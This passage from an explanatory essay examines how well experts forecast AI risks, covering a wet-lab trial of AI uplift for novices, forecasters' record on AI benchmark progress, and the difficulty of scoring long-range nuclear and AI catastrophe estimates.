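AI has passed the test, but experts do not seem to have raised their estimate of the yearly risk to 1.5 percent. In a later survey of 77 forecasters, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3 percent, even though the question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different participants, and some of the later group may not have known about o3's result. Still, experts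 may be poor at predicting how a breakthrough will change their own estimates.

The later survey also compared predictions with the results of an experiment. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to rebuilding a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of the group with AI to complete the three main tasks, compared with 12 percent of the other group. In fact, 5.2 percent of the group with AI (four people) and 6.6 percent of the other group (five people) completed them, so the experiment showed no clear benefit from AI.

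Virologists made the worst predictions, expecting 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected 16 percent. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 percent if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in a future trial.

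The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. But it will probably remain a useful caution about forecasting, because experts overestimated how much AI would help even though they knew from experience that keeping cells alive in a laboratory is different from answering questions on a virology test.

### The record on AI progress

Forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own March 2025 projection of how capable AI would be by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued was also too low.

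Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median prediction for AI's 2025 score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where AI scored about 20 percentage points higher than they expected.

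This record is a good reason to distrust estimates that assume slow progress, but it does not show that experts underestimate the danger, because the danger also depends on who uses an ability and what defences others build. In biology, experts underestimated how soon AI would succeed on a test but overestimated how soon it would succeed in a laboratory. Faster progress could produce better ways to find missiles, but it could also produce better decoys and fewer false alarms.

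### Forecasts that nobody can check

Unlike predictions about AI tests, Guest's cannot be scored within a year or two. Thirty years without nuclear war would be 90 percent likely if the true risk over that period were 10 percent, and 87 percent likely if it were 13 percent, so that outcome would hardly help anyone decide which number was right.

Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them read and advise each other. The contributors to *Converging Risks* include Horowitz, Lohn and Inglesby, who make similar arguments in their own work. Geist and Lohn warned that the AI researchers at their workshops were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so Complacents may have been underrepresented. All three workshops took place in the United States, and Russian or Chinese missile officers might have ranked the dangers differently.

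Few people understand both AI and a field such as nuclear command, so it is difficult to find more experts. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered using superforecasters or language models that imitate experts. Some simulated experts' estimates closely match those of real experts. Simulated experts would be cheaper, but they would probably also reproduce the mistakes that real experts share.

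A single probability can also hide how little an expert knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses the example of a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. Those faces suggest a one-in-three chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six, depending on the three hidden faces.

The same problem affects estimates of AI catastrophe. In one study, a group of worried experts put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe at 25 percent, 250 times the estimate from a group of sceptics. Lohn points out that one expert might say 25 percent because they have strong evidence that the true chance is about that high, while another might say it with almost no evidence, because the little they have points slightly towards safety.

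Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a disaster will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Experts could cite a great deal of evidence that a strike would fail to destroy every one of a major power's mobile launchers. They would have much less evidence for or against the possibility that a leader would wrongly believe such a strike would work.
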